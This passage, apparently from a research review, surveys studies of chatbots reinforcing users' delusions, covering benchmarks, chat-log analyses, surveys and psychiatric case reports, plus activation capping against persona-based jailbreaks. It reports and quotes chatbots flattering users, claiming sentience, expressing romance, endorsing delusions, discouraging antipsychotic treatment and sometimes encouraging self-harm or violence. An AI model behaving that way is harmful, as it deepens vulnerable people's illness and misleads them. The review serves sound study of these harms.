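If the floor is 10, capping adds 3 units in the direction of the assistant when the position is 7 and does nothing when it is 12. Capping reduced harmful replies to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards) that work by changing the model's persona by nearly 60 per cent. The models did no worse on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, the jailbreaks worked between 65 and 89 per cent of the time, so roughly three in ten would still work with it.

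Lu and colleagues also replayed a few conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a user came to believe that they were discovering a new kind of mind in Qwen, and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real." With capping and the same user messages, Qwen hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, the uncapped model promised to be with a withdrawn user forever, while the capped one suggested contact with other people. These examples are promising but few, and the models were smaller than leading commercial ones and did no step-by-step reasoning before replying.

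### Where conversations settle

In physics, an attractor is a state that a system settles into from many starting points, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for something similar in language models by having them debate each other for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. They turned each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and removed the part due to the topic.

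When two copies of the same model debated, their replies moved towards a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. The replies moved towards similar regions when the researchers stopped assigning sides, and when they repeated some of the debates. When different models debated, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

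One of the statistics is weaker evidence than it seems. Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and take a result above 1 to mean that the regions are separate. But the average squared distance between two groups includes the spread of each, so the result cannot be below 1. Two groups with the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less. The plotted conversations and the repeated runs are better evidence.

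Anthropic reported in 2025 that copies of Claude Opus 4 in conversation with each other tended to reach what it called a "spiritual bliss" state. According to Ko and Geiping, this happened in more than 90 per cent of such conversations, which moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's enthusiasm, in a loop much like the one between a user and an agreeable chatbot. Because no user was involved, the result suggests that a chatbot can itself steer a long conversation, though a person is free to change the subject or leave.

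### Thirty days with a worsening user

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, wrote a script of 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from a fictional man sliding towards psychosis, and a clinical psychologist checked it. On the first day he is stressed by work and asks whether companies track his data. On the second he has noticed advertisements that match his conversations at home. By the tenth he is asking whether coordinated efforts target people like him to alter their thoughts, and a few days later he thinks his family are repeating what he reads online.

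The researchers sent the same messages to 15 models in November and December 2025. Four trained psychology students rated each reply on a scale from 1 (naive engagement) to 4 (a stable clinical framing, in which the model consistently treated the messages as signs of a possible mental health problem). The researchers also recorded whether the model advised the man to use chatbots less or stop using them. In the table, "stable" means the first of at least three consecutive days rated 4.

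| Model | First clinical framing | Stable framing | Days with advice to step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 5 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 10 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Day 6 | Day 9 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Day 21 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | Day 24 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Day 21 | Day 22 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Day 22 | Day 27 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 25 | 1 |
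| Claude Opus 4 | Day 24 | Day 27 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 3 | Day 26 | Never | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Never | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never | 0 |

Sterna and colleagues describe four trajectories, each harmful in a different way. The four models in the last row helped to build the delusion. They became more emotionally supportive as the man got worse, but never treated his decline as a clinical problem. Six others, from Claude Opus 4.1 down to Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised the problem late and often wavered. The two GPT-5.1 models recognised it but kept offering themselves as helpers. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite. On the third day, when the man had slept badly and was worried about surveillance, it told him to step away from the chatbot.

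The researchers call this last response premature, because a person with brief, odd experiences may need reassurance and help in testing them against reality. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 fall into none of the four harmful groups, yet they began using a clinical framing only two or three days after Haiku. It is hard to tell from the script alone on which day concern stops being premature. The test also can't show that advice to step away helps, since a real person might follow it, or might take it as a rejection and open a different chatbot.

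Each model also had only one conversation. Because chatbots choose their words partly at random, a rerun could change some of these dates. The difference between the third day and never is more convincing than the difference between the 21st day and the 24th.

Another test ranks some of the same models differently. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced psychosis-bench, a set of 16 scenarios in which an invented user passes through four phases, voicing the first delusional ideas in turns 4 to 6 and becoming grandiose and isolated in turns 7 to 9. The scores measure how far a model confirms delusions, enables harm and offers safety advice. *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My* (Clegg, 2025) reports that Claude 4 did best on all three measures and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did badly in the 30-day script, but there Claude Opus 4 took until day 24 to reach a clinical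 framing, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. A model may respond well to a delusion that becomes obvious within a few turns and still miss one that builds up over weeks. The two tests also use different scoring criteria.

### The app and the programming interface

Researchers usually test a model through its API, which lets software send messages to the model directly. Ordinary users go through an app or website, which may add hidden instructions, moderation filters and memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Another model, Kimi K2, wrote the user's messages, and research assistants copied them into ChatGPT by hand.

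The 14 opening messages were about conspiracies, manic or psychotic experiences, and open-ended speculation. Two assistants marked every instance of eight behaviours and rated the strength of each from 1 to 3. The table gives the average total strength per turn, so a higher number can mean more instances or stronger ones.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
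|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Pushing back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in the ChatGPT app, so testing only the API would have overestimated how badly it behaved in the app. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app, if anything, but with 14 conversations for each version, that difference could easily be chance. In the app, GPT-5 scored less than a third as high as GPT-4o for harmful behaviours, though it still flattered the user more than it pushed back.

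Totals can also hide differences in timing. In the app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent towards the end. GPT-5's pattern is better for a user who is getting worse. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o praised the user for "turning quiet suspicion into structured scrutiny" and offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials.

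Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with those of a mid-August test that used the same opening messages. GPT-4o's behaviour had hardly changed, but GPT-5 had gone from showing about ten times more harmful than protective behaviour to a similar imbalance in the other direction. An unannounced update is the likely reason, although only OpenAI could confirm it. A model's safety score may therefore be out of date within two months, even if the company has not released a new version.

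### Replaying real conversations

Invented users may not write like real ones. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 589 conversation excerpts from 18 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. For each user message, the model being tested receives the conversation up to that point and writes a reply. The researchers score that reply, then replace it with the original chatbot's reply before moving on to the user's next message.

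The scores cover 16 behaviours. The table gives the share of replies that showed "delusional" behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, and the share that showed sycophantic ones.

| Source of the replies | Delusional | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversations, mostly with GPT-4o | 86.2% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | about 21% |
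| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 9.9% |

Every model, including GPT-4o itself, did better than the chatbot in the original conversations. The researchers had picked stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so any second attempt would probably look better. The drop from 50.3 per cent for the retested GPT-4o to 15.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 is a fairer measure of progress. Moore and colleagues add that the original app may have used memory or hidden instructions that their test leaves out, in which case the test would understate the problem.

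A model that rarely flatters users can still be unsafe. Qwen3.5-9B was the least sycophantic model, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0 per cent of the replies checked for this, compared with 63.2 per cent for GPT-5.4. Asking a model to reason for longer before replying made little difference. The reasoning of Qwen's larger model sometimes justified a bad answer, for instance by treating a conversation about the model's own sentience as a story in which it could call itself alive.

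Longer conversation histories made several behaviours worse. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm when users expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. For GPT-5.4, every extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and the rate of behaviour such as declaring affection by about 6, even after the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way.

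This is better evidence of drift than the Assistant Axis conversations, because the user's latest message stays the same and only the history changes. But part of the effect may come from making the tested model continue a conversation with another chatbot's replies, which it might never have written itself.

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) had also studied conversation history, using five models, in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*. Moore and colleagues report that the researchers gave the models the history of a single simulated conversation and coded 200 items by hand. Sterna and colleagues credit the study with showing that accumulated context brings out differences between models. A test that sends each model one alarming message would miss those differences.

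### Changes from one generation to the next

Newer models have mostly done better, though not steadily. In the 30-day script, GPT-5.1 recognised the problem earlier than GPT-4o, and the Claude 4.5 models recognised it earlier than all the older Claude models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised it too, unlike Gemini 2.5. But Claude Haiku 3.5 recognised it on day 22, while the later and larger Claude Sonnet 4 never did. In DelusionEval, GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-5.4 did better than both. The rate of relationship-building behaviour was 13.6 per cent in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27.0 per cent in the newer and larger Claude Opus 4.7.

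The improvements are large enough to suggest that companies can reduce this behaviour when they try. Kirgis and colleagues point out that GPT-5 was released after a period of intense criticism and lawsuits. None of these delusion tests covers GPT-6 Astra, and many of the models with the worst scores are several versions old.

### Reminders and warning scores

Activation capping requires access to a model's internals, and for most commercial chatbots only the company has that access. A simpler approach is to remind the model how it should behave. Leins, Haase and colleagues tested this in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), using 1,200 conversations in which models played students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The students' symptoms tended to fade over 28 turns. A short reminder to stay in character reduced this drift by 22 to 27 per cent, and repeating the full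 description of the student reduced it by 35 to 38 per cent.

When another model read the recent conversation and wrote specific corrections, such as an instruction to show more distraction, drift fell by 87 per cent. This is probably an overestimate, because the correcting model saw scores from the same 18-item questionnaire that the researchers used to measure success, and it was also one of the four judges. Waiting until drift appeared worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule, so monitoring seems more useful for deciding what to correct than when to correct it.

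Reminders may not work as well for an assistant talking to a distressed person, because the model would have to resist the user as well as remember its role. *AI Psychosis* (2026) offers evidence closer to that case. It reports that conditioning the chatbot's replies on a running score of delusion-related language in the user's messages substantially weakened the escalation of such language. This is promising, but the score measures only language, and clinicians would have to determine whether a user who writes less about a delusion also believes in it less.

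### Judges and invented users

A chatbot usually grades these tests, because human graders are slow and expensive. In the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5 agreed with each human grader slightly more than the two humans agreed with each other (correlations of about 0.5, against 0.41). On sycophancy, the correlation between the two humans was only 0.21. The AI judge therefore looks no worse than a human grader, but neither is a reliable standard. The two humans agreed much more on whether a reply referred the user to help (0.68), which is easier to see in the text.

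DelusionEval used GPT-5.1 as the judge. In an earlier check by Moore and colleagues, this kind of judge matched people's majority verdict 77.9 per cent of the time. With more than one verdict in five wrong, a gap of two or three points between models means little, but such errors are very unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Human judges also need precise instructions. The students in Sterna and colleagues' study at first hardly agreed on when a model had told the man to stop using it (0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and the researchers had to redefine the category and code it again.

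The invented users are a bigger problem because their messages are fixed in advance. The man in the 30-day script sends the same message on day 20 whether the chatbot has spent two weeks agreeing with him or urging him to see a doctor. This makes the comparison between models fair, but good advice can't change what he does. A model that objects early also gets a month of evidence that its objections have failed, which a real conversation wouldn't provide in quite the same form.

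A model that plays the user can react to the chatbot, but it reacts as its instructions require. Kirgis and colleagues told Kimi K2 to be very trusting, to let itself be led into delusional thinking, and never to end the conversation. This is a reasonable way to look for danger, but the rates they found apply to an unusually willing user. The simulated user may also break character, as the simulated students did, and become calmer or wilder than the researchers intended. Lu and colleagues used three simulators to reduce the influence of any one, and found the same pattern with each.

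In one of the audit's conversations, GPT-5 repeatedly urged the user, played by Kimi K2, to seek help, and the user finally agreed to call a crisis line. The user then claimed to be in an ambulance, and later at the hospital, while still typing messages to GPT-5. GPT-5 responded encouragingly throughout and did not question the story, which made no sense. A grader would count the referrals to help as a success, even though nobody had gone to hospital.

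## Chat logs, case reports and clinicians' surveys

Researchers who study real conversations don't have to invent users and guess how they would behave. But they see only the conversations people choose to share, and people have little reason to share ones that didn't harm them.

### Nineteen users who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed the logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. Many came from the Human Line Project, a support group for such users. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where they recorded the model, it was usually GPT-4o (81.0 per cent) and sometimes GPT-5 (11.8 per cent).

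One user was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character, and fell in love with it. Another came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. A third showed the chatbot articles and friends' accounts as evidence that it was not sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that their discovery had put them in danger. One person died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

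The researchers drew up 28 codes, each describing something that a user or a chatbot might write. Gemini 3 Flash read every message, with the three before it for context, and scored from 0 to 10 how well the message matched each code. The minimum score for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for the most sensitive ones.

People checked a sample of 560 of these judgements. They rejected 116 of the 299 matches and found 8 that the model had missed, so the percentages below are more likely to be too high than too low. Each is an average across the 19 users, so the heaviest user, whose log has 121,415 messages, counts no more than anyone else.

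| Code | Share of that speaker's messages | Matches that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
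| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

Moore and colleagues found some form of sycophancy in more than 80 per cent of chatbot messages, according to their text, or more than 70 per cent, according to a chart caption. Both figures are high, but the category is broader than unwarranted agreement because it includes restating what the user said, which good listeners also do.

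Telling users that their ideas have historic or cosmic importance is closer to what most people would call flattery. Gemini flagged this in 37.5 per cent of chatbot messages, but people confirmed only 4 of the 13 matches they checked. If that proportion held throughout the logs, the true share would be about 12 per cent, though 13 messages are too few for a firm correction. The human raters also barely agreed with each other on this code, with an agreement score of 0.17 out of 1. The figure for claims of sentience is much more reliable, and such claims appeared in 18 of the 19 logs.

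Because messages about suicide and violence are sensitive, two researchers read every one that Gemini had flagged. They confirmed that 69 user messages expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2 per cent of these cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent. In 9.9 per cent, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm.

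Moore and colleagues also confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about others. The chatbot discouraged violence in only 16.7 per cent of these cases. In most places they report that it encouraged violence in a third of them, but in one passage they give 17 per cent. Only two of the 19 people sent five or more such messages, so these rates describe the experience of very few users.

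The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, which explains why delusions are common in the rest. They also had no logs from heavy users who came to no harm, and a chatbot might affirm those users in 65 per cent of its messages too.

### Messages that go with longer conversations

Moore and colleagues tested whether some kinds of message go with longer conversations. For each code, they fitted this equation to the messages:

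log(messages remaining) = b₀ + b₁ × (1 if the message matches the code, otherwise 0) + b₂ × (share of the conversation already over)

The value e^b₁ is the ratio of the number of messages remaining after a match to the number remaining after a message without one. The rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. It was also longer, apparently by more than half, after the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

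The equation can't show that declarations of love keep people talking. A message halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 after it, while one halfway through a conversation of 20 has 10. Once the equation allows for how much of the conversation is over, the number of messages still to come depends mostly on the conversation's total length. The result shows that romantic messages are concentrated in long conversations, perhaps because conversations take many messages to become romantic. The researchers' conclusion that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations" goes further than this analysis allows.

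A better test would take all the conversations that reached, say, 50 messages, and compare how much longer they lasted depending on whether the chatbot had just declared its love. Even then, a user who was already attached to the chatbot might both invite such a declaration and stay longer.

The order of messages is more informative. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it too, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. That baseline includes conversations about mathematics and career advice, but the chatbots were at least not discouraging these users.

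### Who influences whom

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used chat logs from 19 people, apparently the same ones, to estimate how much users and chatbots each influence the other towards delusion. They counted a message as delusional if it seemed to express belief in something impossible or highly implausible. By this measure, 15.3 per cent of the users' messages and 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' were delusional.

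Their statistical model predicts whether the next message will be delusional from the delusional messages before it. Each one gives a push that fades with every turn:

push after *t* turns = β × e^(−λ*t*)

Here β is the initial strength of the push and λ is the rate at which it fades, so the push falls to half its initial strength after (ln 2) ÷ λ turns. Pushes add up if new ones arrive before earlier ones fade. The total is measured in log-odds, the same scale as H in Ghosh and colleagues' model of belief.

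| Influence | Initial strength (β) | Half-life (turns) | Average total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect soon disappears. The chatbot's effect on the user starts weaker but becomes the stronger of the two after about two turns. The chatbot's own earlier messages have the largest average effect, roughly tripling the odds that its next message will be delusional (an increase of 1.09 in log-odds). The chatbot's average effect on the user is to raise the odds of a delusional message by a little under half.

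This can be reconciled with Lu and colleagues' finding that a model's persona depends mostly on the user's latest message. The latest message may have the greatest immediate effect while the chatbot's earlier replies keep adding smaller ones. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one. Their result also suggests that starting a new conversation might help a user, provided the chatbot's memory doesn't carry over the old one.

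The researchers then removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, so that the chatbot only echoed a person who would have become deluded anyway. This version fitted the logs much worse, with a test statistic of 2,988, when chance alone would rarely produce a value above 8.

So the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's, even after allowing for what the user had already written. Statisticians call this Granger causality, but one thing can help to predict another without causing it. If a conversation turns to telepathy, both sides may write delusional messages for the next ten turns because of the topic, and whoever writes first will seem to influence the other.

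Gemini's labelling of the messages could also create some of the effect. It read each message together with the three before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made an ambiguous answer from the user look delusional. The labels also describe what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish causation without an experiment. Their analysis makes it harder to argue that chatbots only echo their users, but it doesn't show how much less deluded these people would have been with a different chatbot.

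### What companies count

Nineteen logs can't show how common such conversations are. Companies can search all their users' conversations, and in October 2025 OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a given week, about 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

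ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to about 560,000 people (0.07 per cent) and 1.2 million people. With 900 million users and the same rates, they would be 630,000 and 1.35 million. But OpenAI produced the estimates by automated analysis, which makes mistakes, and nobody outside the company has validated them.

When something is this rare, even a small error rate matters a great deal. If the software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, which would be an excellent record for a psychiatric test, it would produce 400,000 false alarms among 800 million people, and only 160,000 of the cases in OpenAI's total would be real. The software will also miss people, such as those who use euphemisms or whose delusions sound plausible.

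Even a perfect count would not show how many people ChatGPT had made ill. People with psychosis and mania use chatbots too. If one user in 1,000 were psychotic or manic in any given week for unrelated reasons (another invented rate), there would be 800,000 such users even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. The number of cases it causes is:

users × (rate among users − rate the same people would have had without it)

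OpenAI's figure is at best an estimate of the first rate. ChatGPT could be causing many of these cases or none, and it could be preventing others. The weekly figure also can't be converted into a yearly one, because it isn't known how many of the same people are counted from week to week.

Anthropic's figures cannot be compared with OpenAI's 0.07 per cent because they measure different things. Moore and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that 2.9 per cent of Claude conversations are "affective", meaning that people wanted emotional support, advice or companionship. This is a share of conversations rather than of people, and it describes what users came for, not whether they were unwell. Anthropic more recently found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations about personal guidance, which is a measure of Claude's behaviour.

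### Psychiatric records and a survey of psychologists

Clinicians can examine the patient as well as the text. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* describes a search of 578,058 records from 215,712 people who had received mental health care. Software and then people screened the records, leaving 73 patients. Raters classified 28 of them as having "AI psychosis" and another 28 as having psychotic symptoms with AI-related content. The other 17 had neutral interactions with AI.

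The 28 cases of AI psychosis make up about one in 7,700 of the patients (0.013 per cent). Their median age was 27.5, and 19 were men. In 24 cases, the records dated from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. That fits the theory that this model was unusually harmful, but it could also be because chatbots were gaining users and clinicians were beginning to ask about them.

The most useful result is that the first two groups were the same size. The raters linked the illness to chatbot use in this way in the first group, while the second had psychosis that featured AI but that the raters did not call AI psychosis. A study that only searched psychotic patients' notes for mentions of AI would mix the two groups. The raters agreed in 86.1 per cent of cases, so clinicians reading the notes can tell the groups apart reasonably well, but this agreement does not show that the groups have different causes.

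In Denmark, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched psychiatric notes and found 38 patients with harmful effects from chatbot use. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that the most common effects were delusions, suicidality and self-harm. Au Yeung and colleagues report that research on health records has also suggested that eating disorders and other existing conditions worsened.

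The true numbers are probably higher, since chatbot use appears in the notes only if the patient mentions it or the clinician asks. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, points out that some patients say they use a chatbot but don't say what they have told it. In such cases, the psychiatrist may never learn that the patient has been discussing their delusions with the chatbot.

A rate per patient would also be more informative if researchers knew how many patients use chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* estimates that roughly 25 to 50 per cent of people use chatbots for mental health, based on surveys of the general population and of chatbot users. There are few estimates for people in psychiatric care.

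Psychologists seem to encounter the problem more often than these records suggest. In an April 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association, 15 per cent of psychologists reported patients with distorted thinking or delusions related to chatbots. The share of patients affected could be much lower. If each psychologist treated 100 people and those 15 per cent had one such patient each, the rate among patients would be 0.15 per cent. "Distorted thinking" is also a much broader category than psychosis. Therapists use similar terms for everyday habits, such as always expecting the worst, which a flattering chatbot might well encourage without causing delusions.

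### What 185 people reported

Medical records miss people who never see a psychiatrist. Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 accounts that the Human Line Project collected through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026, so their sample includes some of these people. Users submitted 95 of the accounts, and relatives, partners, friends and others submitted 90.

Pairs of raters with clinical experience found clear signs of delusions in 102 accounts. In 50 of those, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Grandiose delusions were more common (58 accounts) than persecutory ones (35), and the most common theme was that the AI was conscious (47). Of all 185 accounts, 56.8 per cent mentioned isolation, 33.0 per cent the breakdown of a relationship and 16.8 per cent the loss of a job. Four described a death by suicide. Only eight mentioned recovery, though people who have recovered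 may be less likely to fill in such a form.

The answers differed greatly depending on who filled in the form. Of the people writing about themselves, 54.7 per cent reported a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 8.9 per cent of those writing about someone else. The form for relatives and friends did not ask about diagnoses, so the combined figure of 32.4 per cent is almost certainly too low. That form did ask directly whether the person had isolated themselves, which may partly explain why isolation was 53.9 percentage points more common in second-hand accounts.

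People who have lost touch with reality may also not recognise it, and relatives may be more likely to write about the worst cases, so neither group's answers can be assumed to be correct. Delusions were also hard to judge from short written accounts, and the raters agreed only moderately (0.52).

In most of the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April 2025 OpenAI released its overly flattering version of GPT-4o and introduced memory across conversations. These changes may have contributed, but the timing could also reflect ChatGPT's growing number of users and the form's opening in August 2025, when events from that spring and summer would have been fresh in people's minds.

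The Human Line Project also supplied many of the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, so some people may appear in both collections. The logs and the accounts match on several points, such as how often people believed that AI was conscious, but the match would be stronger evidence if the people had come from separate sources.

### Four patients

Case reports include details that counts leave out, such as other possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, then slept about five hours in six nights. He was also under stress at work, had gambling debts and was still affected by the death of a parent a few years earlier. By the time he reached hospital, he believed that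 his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it.

He gave his doctors a transcript of a long conversation with GPT-4o that began after he had taken the drugs. It includes the line "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked what mania was, the chatbot replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was seeking help. Even after he arrived at hospital, it suggested that others might mistake a spiritual experience for illness. It also gave some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan.

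Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The order of events and his severe lack of sleep support their view. His recovery doesn't settle the question, because his care plan banned ChatGPT but he was also sleeping again, had stopped taking drugs and was receiving treatment.

Whatever caused the mania, the chatbot probably made him harder to treat when he was most at risk, and the evidence for this narrower harm is better. In the emergency department, he refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and told staff that a chatbot's advice had influenced him. The transcript confirms that the chatbot had discouraged him from taking it. He later accepted the drug on the ward.

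Olisaeloka and colleagues summarise a case from the United States in which a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which reassured her that she was not crazy. She had been using the chatbot intensively, but she had also been sleeping badly and taking prescribed stimulants for ADHD, which again makes it harder to tell how much the chatbot contributed.

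*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes the third patient, a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. The chatbot told her falsely that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its answers to her questions about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital after a week without sleep. She had delusions of grandeur and was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians.

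This is a rare case in which hallucination and sycophancy, in the language-model senses, appear in the same medical report. But the girl had a family history of mood disorder, probably had a viral infection, and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Doctors later diagnosed her with bipolar disorder. She recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to the chatbot, so her lack of sleep may not have been a cause separate from her chatbot use. The chatbot could have contributed to her illness by keeping her awake, regardless of what it wrote. She may equally have been awake because a manic episode was beginning, and talked to the chatbot because no one else was available.

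*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors diagnosed psychosis, but after six weeks of treatment he had improved little. He had also gone from spending a few hours on games and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have kept his delusions going, but it can't have started them, because they came first. Researchers who met him only at the end of those six weeks might have concluded that the chatbot had caused them.

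### Cause, aggravation or subject matter

Delusions have long featured new technology. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper about patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, sometimes through invisible wires attached to the bed. One view is that chatbots likewise shape the content of an illness without causing it, and that the same people would otherwise have had delusions about radio waves or the secret police.

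Unlike a radio, a chatbot can respond to a person's delusions. The chatbot in Shah and Morrin's case approved of each new belief and added detail to it, and it argued against the doctors. Au Yeung and colleagues consider this joint construction of a delusion new. The closest older parallel is *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which one person takes on another's delusions. Mehta and colleagues' result is also evidence that chatbots do more than supply the subject matter of delusions, although a shared topic could explain part of that result.

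The best-supported possibility is that a chatbot could worsen an illness it didn't cause. In the transcripts, chatbots validated delusions and discouraged treatment when users were already unwell. It is harder to show that a chatbot has caused psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Many of the reported users had no psychiatric history, but the same is true of many people who have a first episode of psychosis without using a chatbot. But the usual confounders, such as exhaustion and drug use, don't rule out a causal role, because a chatbot could trigger psychosis in someone who would not have developed it from those factors alone.

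Early psychosis may also cause heavy chatbot use rather than result from it. People who are becoming psychotic often sleep badly, withdraw from their friends and develop ideas that they can't easily share, and all three make a chatbot attractive, especially at night. Olisaeloka and colleagues think it equally plausible that existing vulnerability leads to heavy use, which then makes the condition worse. If so, heavy use could be both an early symptom and a cause of worsening illness, and a simple correlation between use and illness couldn't separate the two.

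*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles, but it describes those on AI psychosis as proposing possible links between chatbots and delusions. What would help most is a comparison group. Researchers could recruit people with a first episode of psychosis, along with people of the same age, sex and background who had not become ill, and compare their chatbot use. Suppose that 60 of 200 patients had used chatbots intensively, compared with 30 of 200 others:

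odds ratio = (60 ÷ 140) ÷ (30 ÷ 170) = 2.4

With these invented numbers, the odds of heavy use would be 2.4 times higher among the patients. Timestamps would let the researchers count only use from before the first symptoms, though symptoms can begin months before anyone notices them. The researchers would also need to measure sleep, drug use and loneliness in both groups. Comparing patients who use chatbots with patients who don't would instead test whether chatbots change the form or course of an illness that has already begun.

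Companies could run a stronger test by releasing a new model to randomly chosen users a few weeks before others. The two groups would be comparable, so if one showed more signs of psychosis, reverse causation could not explain the difference. This would still not show how many people chatbots harm compared with having no chatbot, but with hundreds of millions of users it could detect effects far too rare for an ordinary trial. Moore and colleagues have called on companies to share anonymised data on harmful events, including borderline ones, with independent researchers.

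### Whether "AI psychosis" should be a diagnosis

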